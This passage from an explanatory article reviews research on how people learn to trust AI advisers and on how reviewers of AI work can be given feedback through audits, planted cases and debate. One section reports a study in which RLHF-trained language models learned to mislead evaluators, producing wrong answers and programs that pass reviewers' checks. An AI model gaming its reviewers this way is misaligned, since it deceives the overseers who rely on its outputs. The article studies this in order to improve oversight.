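| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |

People who received feedback relied less on an assistant that had been wrong. When people received no feedback, the gap associated with the assistant's record, 38 versus 48 per cent, could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to the conditions.

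The assistant also had a harder task in Experiment 3. In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Feedback protected people from an assistant that had always been wrong, but it made them easier to mislead if the assistant had always been right. Trusting the assistant was reasonable after four correct answers, but the environment was wicked, in Hogarth and colleagues' sense, because the fifth answer was always wrong.

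The hints in Experiment 3 stated an answer without argument. They changed fewer minds than conversations did, but the effect of a good track record was not reliably smaller with hints than with conversations. People may therefore learn to treat an assistant's answer much like any other cue, by noticing how often it is right, while conversation makes the advice more persuasive whatever the assistant's track record.

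Feedback did not always stop people from following bad advice. In Experiment 1, students who had seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent switched to its answer. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The students also thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

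People without feedback still noticed some of the assistant's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81 per cent of its true answers and 48 per cent of its false ones. But those who had heard only false answers relied on it just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

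The participants were undergraduates at one American university who had five short conversations in a single session and earned nothing for being right. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5. The researchers also assigned the answers that the assistant argued for, so its mistakes may have looked different from those an AI makes when its task is to help. People who use an assistant for months, with money or their health at stake, might learn more about it, although they would seldom get such prompt and certain feedback.

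### Trust that starts high

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. All 263 decision-makers received feedback, and their adviser had been right either every time or half the time.

| Share who switched to the adviser's answer | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 83% | 50% |
| Fifth, after a perfect record | 90% | 51% |
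| Fifth, after being right half the time | 55% | 45% |

The researchers conclude that people trust an AI from the start and lose that trust when they see it fail, instead of building it up slowly. The results for the half-right AI support the claim that people lose trust, but the evidence that trust doesn't also grow is weaker. Trust had little room to rise above 83 per cent, and the advice in the first conversations was mostly correct, which made it easier to accept. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74 to 90 per cent. In Experiment 3, people were also much more likely to follow a reliable assistant if feedback had confirmed its earlier answers.

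Human advisers gained nothing from a perfect record, possibly because they didn't know enough to explain the correct answers they had to defend. If an adviser gave a bad reason for a correct answer, the listener would have little cause to expect a good answer next time.

Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues described it in 2015, while Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people sometimes trust algorithms too much. The fall to 55 per cent in the fourth experiment is not clear evidence of aversion, because an adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than guessing. A proper test requires an AI that makes visible mistakes but is still more accurate than the person it advises.

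People can also underuse a good AI without seeing it fail. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether 160 people were over 21, and never told them the true ages. Participants were right 61.8 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's recommendation and 66.2 per cent afterwards, but the AI alone was right 76.3 per cent of the time.

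Half of the participants had read that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time and did better than most humans, but their final judgments were no more accurate than those of participants who hadn't read this. At the end, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent in the other group. Nobody had told them how often their own judgments were right, so many may have thought they were among the humans who could do better than the AI.

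The AI in this study gave only a one-line recommendation. In Experiment 3 of Jones and colleagues, people also followed advice much less often when it came as a bare hint than when it came in a conversation. Whether people rely on an AI too much or too little may therefore depend as much on how it presents its advice as on how accurate it is.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

People who get no feedback can still learn something about an adviser from how often it agrees with them. If a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors on two-option questions are independent, then

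chance that they agree = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

Someone who is right 71 per cent of the time will agree with an 80 per cent accurate adviser on 63 per cent of questions, and with a 60 per cent accurate adviser on 54 per cent. A person who prefers the adviser that agrees with them more often will therefore usually pick the better one. But the difference shrinks as the person's own accuracy falls, and someone who is only guessing will agree with every adviser half the time. The people who most need advice therefore learn the least about its quality from how often they agree with it.

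In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments on how people choose advisers. The analysis included 360 people. Some judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and others judged when historical events had happened. They worked with two computer-generated advisers in turn and then chose which one to consult on each new question.

| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
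|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more accurate over the less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| Chose the more agreeable over the less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Chose an accurate adviser over an agreeable one | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Without feedback, people preferred the more agreeable adviser in both tasks but the more accurate one only in the dots task. The formula helps to explain why. People were right about 71 per cent of the time on dots but only 59 per cent on dates, so the two advisers' agreement rates on dates differed by less than 4 percentage points. Participants also answered only 15 date questions with each adviser, compared with 60 dot questions. On average, the more accurate adviser would have agreed with them on about half a date question more than the other did, too small a difference to notice.

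Participants without feedback split about evenly between the agreeable adviser and the accurate one, so agreement can't be the only thing people go by. With feedback, they chose the accurate adviser 83 per cent of the time, the strongest preference in any of the experiments.

When a person and an adviser share a bias, their agreement is a misleading sign of the adviser's accuracy. If the recruiter's firm trained its AI on her past hiring decisions, the AI would often agree with her and repeat her mistakes. An assistant that tailors its answers to please her would also seem more accurate than it is.

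Jones and colleagues designed their study so that students couldn't judge the assistant by how often it agreed with them. Whether the assistant was always right or always wrong, it agreed with students on exactly half of the first four questions, and the students had answered half of the four wrongly. Someone who knows a subject well and sees an AI contradict them on easy questions could learn more about its reliability without feedback than those students did.

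### Which cases to leave to the AI

An AI's stated confidence may help people decide when to follow it, but an AI can be overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw moving dots, the AI's answer about which colour was more common, and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and then found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

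| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so lower confidence meant a better answer | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for too much or too little confidence almost completely. Reversed confidence was harder, and 44 per cent of people in that group were still right no more than 60 per cent of the time in the last 20 trials. Li and Steyvers model what happened by converting percentages to log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

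log odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log odds of its stated confidence

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give to its confidence. Participants began with an average *b* of about 0.60 and *w* of about 0.69. So they expected the AI to be right about 65 per cent of the time when it was 50 per cent confident, and 89 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent confident.

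After each outcome, people in the model adjust both numbers in proportion to their surprise. If the AI is wrong after stating 90 per cent confidence, and the learning rate is 0.1, *b* falls to 0.51 and *w* to 0.49. The person now expects the AI to be right 83 per cent of the time when it is that confident. A mistake at 50 per cent confidence would lower only *b*, because the log odds of 50 per cent are zero. In the reversed condition, successful learners ended with a *w* of about −2. The others ended near zero, having learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to trust it less when it was more confident.

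This task was much easier than the recruiter's. One visible number separated the AI's good answers from its bad ones almost perfectly, feedback was immediate, and people had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The recruiter has to think of comparing career changers with graduates, and then record enough disagreements about each group, to find out that she is better with career changers.

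Most research on people working with AI gives them no chance to learn how far to rely on it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. That review had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Participants in the 74 studies typically judged about 30 cases, and only 10 of the studies gave any participants outcome feedback.

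Berger and colleagues measured the gain or loss from working together as

*g* = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. In the recruiter's case, *g* would be positive only if she and the AI together were right more than 78 per cent of the time. Beating her own 68 per cent would not be enough.

| Studies | Number of results | *g* | 95% interval |
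|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than whichever of them was better alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the estimate favored the combination, but its interval includes zero. The difference between these two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

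This evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies compared people who received feedback with similar people who did not, so the tasks, the participants or the AI systems could have caused the difference. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback came from four studies. The direction of the effects stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled, one at a time, for the study characteristics considered in the original review, but researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks in ways that nobody recorded.

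The pattern is at least plausible. A good explanation can make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right, as the conversations in Experiment 3 did. Seeing outcomes would let people learn which explanations tend to come with correct advice. The figures may understate this benefit, because most studies reported average performance over all trials, including those before people had learned anything. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign both feedback and explanations and measure performance in later trials.

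### Several advisers and one result

Learning which AI to trust is harder when several contribute to one outcome. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute for up to seven minutes, players decided how many of their five aircraft should defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. One AI advised them on defence and another on attack.

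Scores depended mainly on when players launched their defenders. Sending them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence AI recommended sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack, even though attack timing affected the score much less. They changed their play less after good games.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser, because the result came only after a series of choices. But they inferred the blame from changes in how people played, and they had no comparison group with faster feedback or a single adviser. Feedback was also only partly delayed, because the screen showed a running score. Players may have held back their attack to keep aircraft in reserve rather than because they blamed the attack AI.

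The naval advisers gave advice on different decisions, unlike advisers who all forecast the same quantity. The final score combined the effects of both decisions, so a single result didn't show players what to change, as with the cues in Todd and Hammond's task. The recruiter would face the same problem if one AI selected applicants and another assigned their sales territories. Her firm could separate the two AIs' effects by assigning some territories at random and then comparing how the selected applicants did.

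### Whether advice improves people's own judgment

An adviser can improve a person's decision without teaching them anything. To find out whether people learn from advice, researchers have to look at the judgments people make on new cases before seeing the advice.

*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports three experiments with human advisers. In the first, 189 students estimated the distances between European capitals. After ten estimates without advice, some began to see another person's estimate before giving a final answer. Nobody was told the true distances. The average error of the estimates that advised students made before seeing the advice fell from about 63 per cent of the true distance to 47 per cent, while students without advice did not improve.

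Without advice, the students' average error was 70.6 per cent. With advice, it was 47.5 per cent in their first estimates, made before they saw the advice for that question, and 42.6 per cent in their final answers. So 23 points of the 28-point difference were already present in the first estimates. Across the experiments, learning accounted for at least three-quarters of the benefit of good advice.

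In the third experiment, advice from the best of 76 earlier participants reduced the error in people's first estimates from about 62 to 34 per cent. Advice from the worst left the error roughly unchanged, at 61 per cent before and 66 per cent after. Telling people their adviser's rank made no reliable difference to how much they learned. People could apparently recognise some bad advice without help, perhaps because it was so implausible.

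Schultze and colleagues think people noticed that their estimates were generally higher or lower than the advice and adjusted them. In the inflation experiments, seeing a few outcomes corrected the same kind of consistent over- or underestimation. Someone who greatly overestimates all European distances can improve a lot by getting a rough sense of scale. The researchers didn't test people after the advice had stopped, so their results don't show how long the improvement lasts.

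Advice may teach people less when they have to learn to tell cases apart. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people saw 160 recommendations from an AI that was much better than they were at judging age, but their own first judgments did not become reliably more accurate. The AI indicated only whether someone was more likely to be over or under 21, without pointing out anything in the face that participants could look for in the next photograph.

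An AI may teach people how confident to be without making them better at the task. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the chance that white blood cells were cancerous. They first judged 100 cells with outcome feedback, then practised with predictions from an AI that was 94 per cent accurate, and finally judged new cells alone. One group saw cautious probabilities from the AI, another saw probabilities that matched its true accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

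Only the group that saw cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which means the typical gap between forecasts and results shrank from 25 points to 20. The share of correct answers rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. Every group had an AI, so practice alone could have produced this rise.

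The AI was accurate enough to justify near-certain probabilities for most cells, but the novices were right only about 70 per cent of the time. Those who saw its accurate probabilities kept giving extreme answers. Those who saw the cautious ones gave fewer, but they did not become reliably better than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they had probably learned mainly to be less sure of themselves. A firm that wanted its recruiter to learn from an AI might therefore show her different probabilities during training than when she has to make a decision.

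## Reviewing AI work when the right answer is seldom known

People who approve or reject AI work in their jobs usually have no list of right answers to check their decisions against. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 changes that an AI system proposes to a company's software, and 50 of them are bad. She rejects 30 of the bad changes and 95 good ones, and approves the rest. Over the following months, 4 of the 20 bad changes she approved cause faults that somebody notices and traces to those changes.

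| | Good | Bad | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 855 | 20, of which 4 surface | 875 |
| Rejected | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| All | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The reviewer sees 4 of the 875 changes she approved fail, a rate of 0.5 per cent, but 20 actually fail, or 2.3 per cent. Nobody uses the 125 changes she rejected, so she never learns that 95 of them, or 76 per cent, were good. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, judges see how the cases they accept turn out, but this reviewer has to assume that an approved change worked unless she sees it fail.

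Her reviewing does some good, because 50 bad changes would have gone through instead of 20 if she had approved everything. But only about 10 of the 50 would have come to light, so she would have seen a failure rate of 1 per cent and might have been just as pleased with her work. She also rejects 95 good changes in order to stop 30 bad ones. That is worthwhile if a bad change does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as losing a good one, but she can't calculate this ratio because she doesn't know how many of the changes she rejected were good and how many were bad.

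She probably meets the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. She catches 60 per cent of bad changes and rejects only 10 per cent of good ones, so she must be noticing something valid. The problem is the feedback, which comes late for a few approvals and never for rejections. The environment may also turn wicked whenever the developer updates the AI, since the new version may make different mistakes.

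### Auditing a random sample

The firm could ask an expert with more time to check a random sample of 25 rejected changes and 100 approved ones. On average, the expert would find that 19 of the 25 rejected changes were good and 2 or 3 of the 100 approved ones were bad.

| Typical audit result | Estimate | 95% interval | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 25 rejected changes were good | 76% | 55% to 91% | 76% |
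| 2 of 100 approved changes were bad | 2% | 0.2% to 7% | 2.3% |

She learns much more from the small sample of rejections than from the approvals. Even at the bottom of its interval, most of her rejections were mistaken, which she could not have discovered from years of ordinary work. The interval for the share of bad approvals includes both the 0.5 per cent she already believed and the 5 per cent she would get by approving changes at random. There is also a 9 per cent chance that the expert would find no bad approvals.

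The same uncertainty affects any estimate of the share of bad changes she catches. Scaling up the results in the table gives 30 bad changes among her rejections and 17.5 among her approvals, so she seems to catch 63 per cent of them. The estimate would have been 100 per cent if the expert had happened to find no bad approvals, and 41 per cent if the expert had found five.

The expert would have to check about 430 of these 875 approvals to learn the failure rate to within about one percentage point. Repeating the small audit is more practical. After four rounds, the expert might have found 9 bad changes among 400 approvals, which gives an interval of about 1 to 4 per cent. That would rule out both 0.5 and 5 per cent, provided that neither the AI nor the reviewer had changed much in the meantime.

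### Output that persuades the reviewer

An audit helps only if the expert can see mistakes that the reviewer missed. Some training methods make those mistakes harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs for which the second predicts high ratings. The first model can raise its predicted ratings with answers that are correct or that only look correct.

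Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to check each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share of outputs that were correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

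| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the earlier model (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely even more on their tests.

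For programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available instead of using human ratings, because they had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests. That part of the study therefore shows what happens when a model is trained to pass the checks its reviewers tend to use. The models were small and from an earlier generation, and the evaluators had little time. But when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

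The software reviewer approves 40 per cent of bad changes. If retraining the AI raised that to 64 per cent, roughly as in the first row, she would approve 32 bad changes in 1,000 instead of 20. If one in five still came to light, she would see six or seven failures instead of four, a difference that luck could easily produce. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled in the same way.

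Warning people that an AI makes mistakes gives them limited protection against those mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the AI, a version of GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. They answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, while the AI alone answered 75 per cent correctly.

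Measured in log odds, they moved only about half as far towards the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the AI's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had got the AI to contradict itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. In another 20, the AI had simply given the correct answer during the conversation.

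Some participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but it did not help overall, and their final Brier scores were worse. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Looking things up may therefore make a reviewer more confident in a mistake. The risk is probably greatest when she has no firm view, since Jones and colleagues found true and false claims equally persuasive to people with low confidence.

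### Debates whose judges learn the answer

A second AI might expose what the first one hides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with people in place of AIs. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge talked to one person, who argued for the right answer half the time.

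This was a good environment for learning. Judges stated a probability, learned the correct answer as soon as the debate ended, and received a score:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Apart from the penalty for length, a judge who was 90 per cent sure lost 0.15 points if right and 3.32 if wrong. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, but they stayed overconfident when they felt most certain. In debates, judgments made with at least 95 per cent confidence were right only 88 per cent of the time.

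The experiment can't show whether seeing the answers taught the judges anything, because every judge saw them. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback because they wanted judges to perform as well as possible, but they note that it may not be available when people use debate on real questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave 21 judges no feedback after their initial training, to limit learning during the test. These judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. The gap was again 10 points, even though AIs did the arguing this time. Debate therefore does not seem to need continual feedback to beat consultancy.

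The more recent *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person judged only one case, about a little-known scientific or technological development, so they had no chance to learn from earlier debates. About half started with a false belief about the development. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy was about 50 per cent.

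A debate could therefore help an auditor as well as a reviewer, but 58 per cent is not far above guessing. The judges in the two story experiments did much better, and they could rely on quotations that the software had checked against the text. Someone reviewing code has a similar advantage because they can run it, while someone reviewing strategic advice has less to check.

### How approval habits change

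Coding agents are AI systems that write software and also run commands, install programs and change files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers who use them have to judge both their code and their actions. It also cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it worked. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that relying on tests in this way is risky.

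Approval habits change with experience. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study of how people use its agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

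These users may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. They may also have become less careful because their mistaken approvals seldom had visible consequences. The figures don't show which approvals and interruptions were right, so we can't tell these explanations apart. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, and the product improved over the same period.

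Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the right answer was known. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

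Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. The testers were not risking their own files, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. But the decline is what we would expect from the low-prevalence effect, since people who see dozens of harmless requests learn to expect another. In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. Firms may get better judgments by asking people to make fewer, larger decisions.

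Asking reviewers how carefully they work cannot replace testing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found that what reviewers of AI-written code did differed from what they said they intended to do.

### Planted cases with known answers

Anthropic's dangerous command was a planted case, a test item with a known answer that someone hides in ordinary work. Airports have long done the same with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says authorities use the results to monitor screeners and send those who fall below a standard for more training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on their performance, because real threats are so rare.

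Planted cases measure misses much more efficiently than audits do. If the firm hid 50 known bad changes among the reviewer's work and she caught 30, the 95 per cent interval for her catch rate would run from about 45 to 74 per cent. The expert who audited 100 approvals found only two misses. Planting would also nearly double the share of bad changes she sees, from 5 to 9.5 per cent, which should make her more willing to reject changes. That would reduce misses, but she already rejects too many good changes. To measure those mistaken rejections, the firm would have to plant known good changes as well.

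The messages that screeners see have a similar gap. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that the system reports when a screener finds or misses a planted image, and when a screener raises an alarm on a bag without one. In that last case, someone has to search the bag to find out whether it contained a real threat.

The main weakness of planted cases is that they may not resemble real failures. Suppose 25 of the 50 bad changes contain obvious errors and 25 contain subtle ones, and the reviewer catches 23 of the first kind and 7 of the second. If the firm plants only obvious errors, she will score about 92 per cent when her true catch rate is 60. Feedback on those cases will also train her on the errors she already finds. Training the AI can widen the gap between planted and real errors. Wen and colleagues' models,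 for example, learned to make fewer of the common errors that people look for. Planted cases taken from last year's failures could then measure how well she spots mistakes that the current AI no longer makes.

Airports have had both this problem and the opposite one, in which planted cases are too easy to recognise as tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some inserted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find. They also advise accounting for each image's difficulty and pooling many results before judging an individual screener. For AI work, the best source of planted cases may be the real failures that audits uncover, as long as the firm keeps replacing them.

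### Recorded predictions and delayed scores

The reviewer could make each audit more informative by writing down how likely she thinks each change is to be good. Suppose she has doubts about 175 of the changes she approves, and these include 15 of the 20 bad ones. An expert who checks 80 of the doubtful changes and 20 of the other 700 can expect to find about 7 bad ones, compared with 2 or 3 in a random sample of 100. To estimate the overall failure rate, the firm would weight the rate found in each group by the group's size.

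This works only if the reviewer is wrong more often when she is unsure. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found this pattern among judges who read debates without taking part. Setting aside judgments made with less than 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the questions, and judges were right on 94 per cent of those. But the method is weaker when the AI's output is persuasive. After training, Wen and colleagues' question-answering models led more people to accept wrong answers with complete confidence. The expert therefore has to keep checking some of the changes that the reviewer felt sure about.

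Predictions can also be scored later. If a year's wait had revealed 12 of the 20 bad approvals instead of 4, her visible failure rate would have risen to 1.4 per cent, much closer to the true rate. Waiting suits work whose right answer will eventually be known, such as an AI's forecast of next year's inflation. It doesn't help with rejected changes unless the firm keeps them and tests them later. The firm may also have replaced the AI by the time the scores arrive, so the reviewer would be learning about a system she no longer reviews.

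### When experts cannot settle the answer

All these remedies except waiting require someone who knows the right answer, and even carefully chosen questions can lack a clear one. Michael and colleagues used questions to which three to five people, reading the story without a time limit, had all given the same answer. Their debaters still rated 10 per cent of the questions as completely arguable and thought the official answer to another 3 per cent was wrong. Flawed questions contributed to 13 per cent of the judges' mistakes in debates.

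A small error rate among experts matters a great deal when bad output is rare. Suppose the expert misjudges 5 per cent of changes, good or bad. If a reviewer approves 100 changes and about 2.3 are bad, the expert will correctly flag about 2.2 bad changes and wrongly flag about 4.9 good ones. The reviewer's failure rate would appear to be about 7 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the "mistakes" she heard about would have been correct decisions.

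If the firm knows the expert's error rate *e*, and it is the same for good and bad changes, it can correct the average:

true failure rate = (share flagged − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

Here that gives (0.071 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 2.3 per cent. The formula can't identify which flags were wrong, so the individual results are still not safe to learn from. A second expert who checked only the seven flagged changes would remove nearly all the false flags if the two experts' errors were independent. Experts misled by the same persuasive argument will confirm each other's mistake. Where the experts disagree, the firm could tell the reviewer that the case is unresolved and leave it out of her score.

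### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

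High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so the article would usually cover a recruiter's AI adviser, but it would not cover most coding agents. The requirement does not apply yet because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

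Article 14 does not require anyone to tell overseers whether their past decisions were right. The software reviewer can already reject any change and knows the AI makes mistakes, but neither helps her discover that three-quarters of her rejections are wrong. Recchia and colleagues' participants also knew their AI could make mistakes but still did worse than the AI alone. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.
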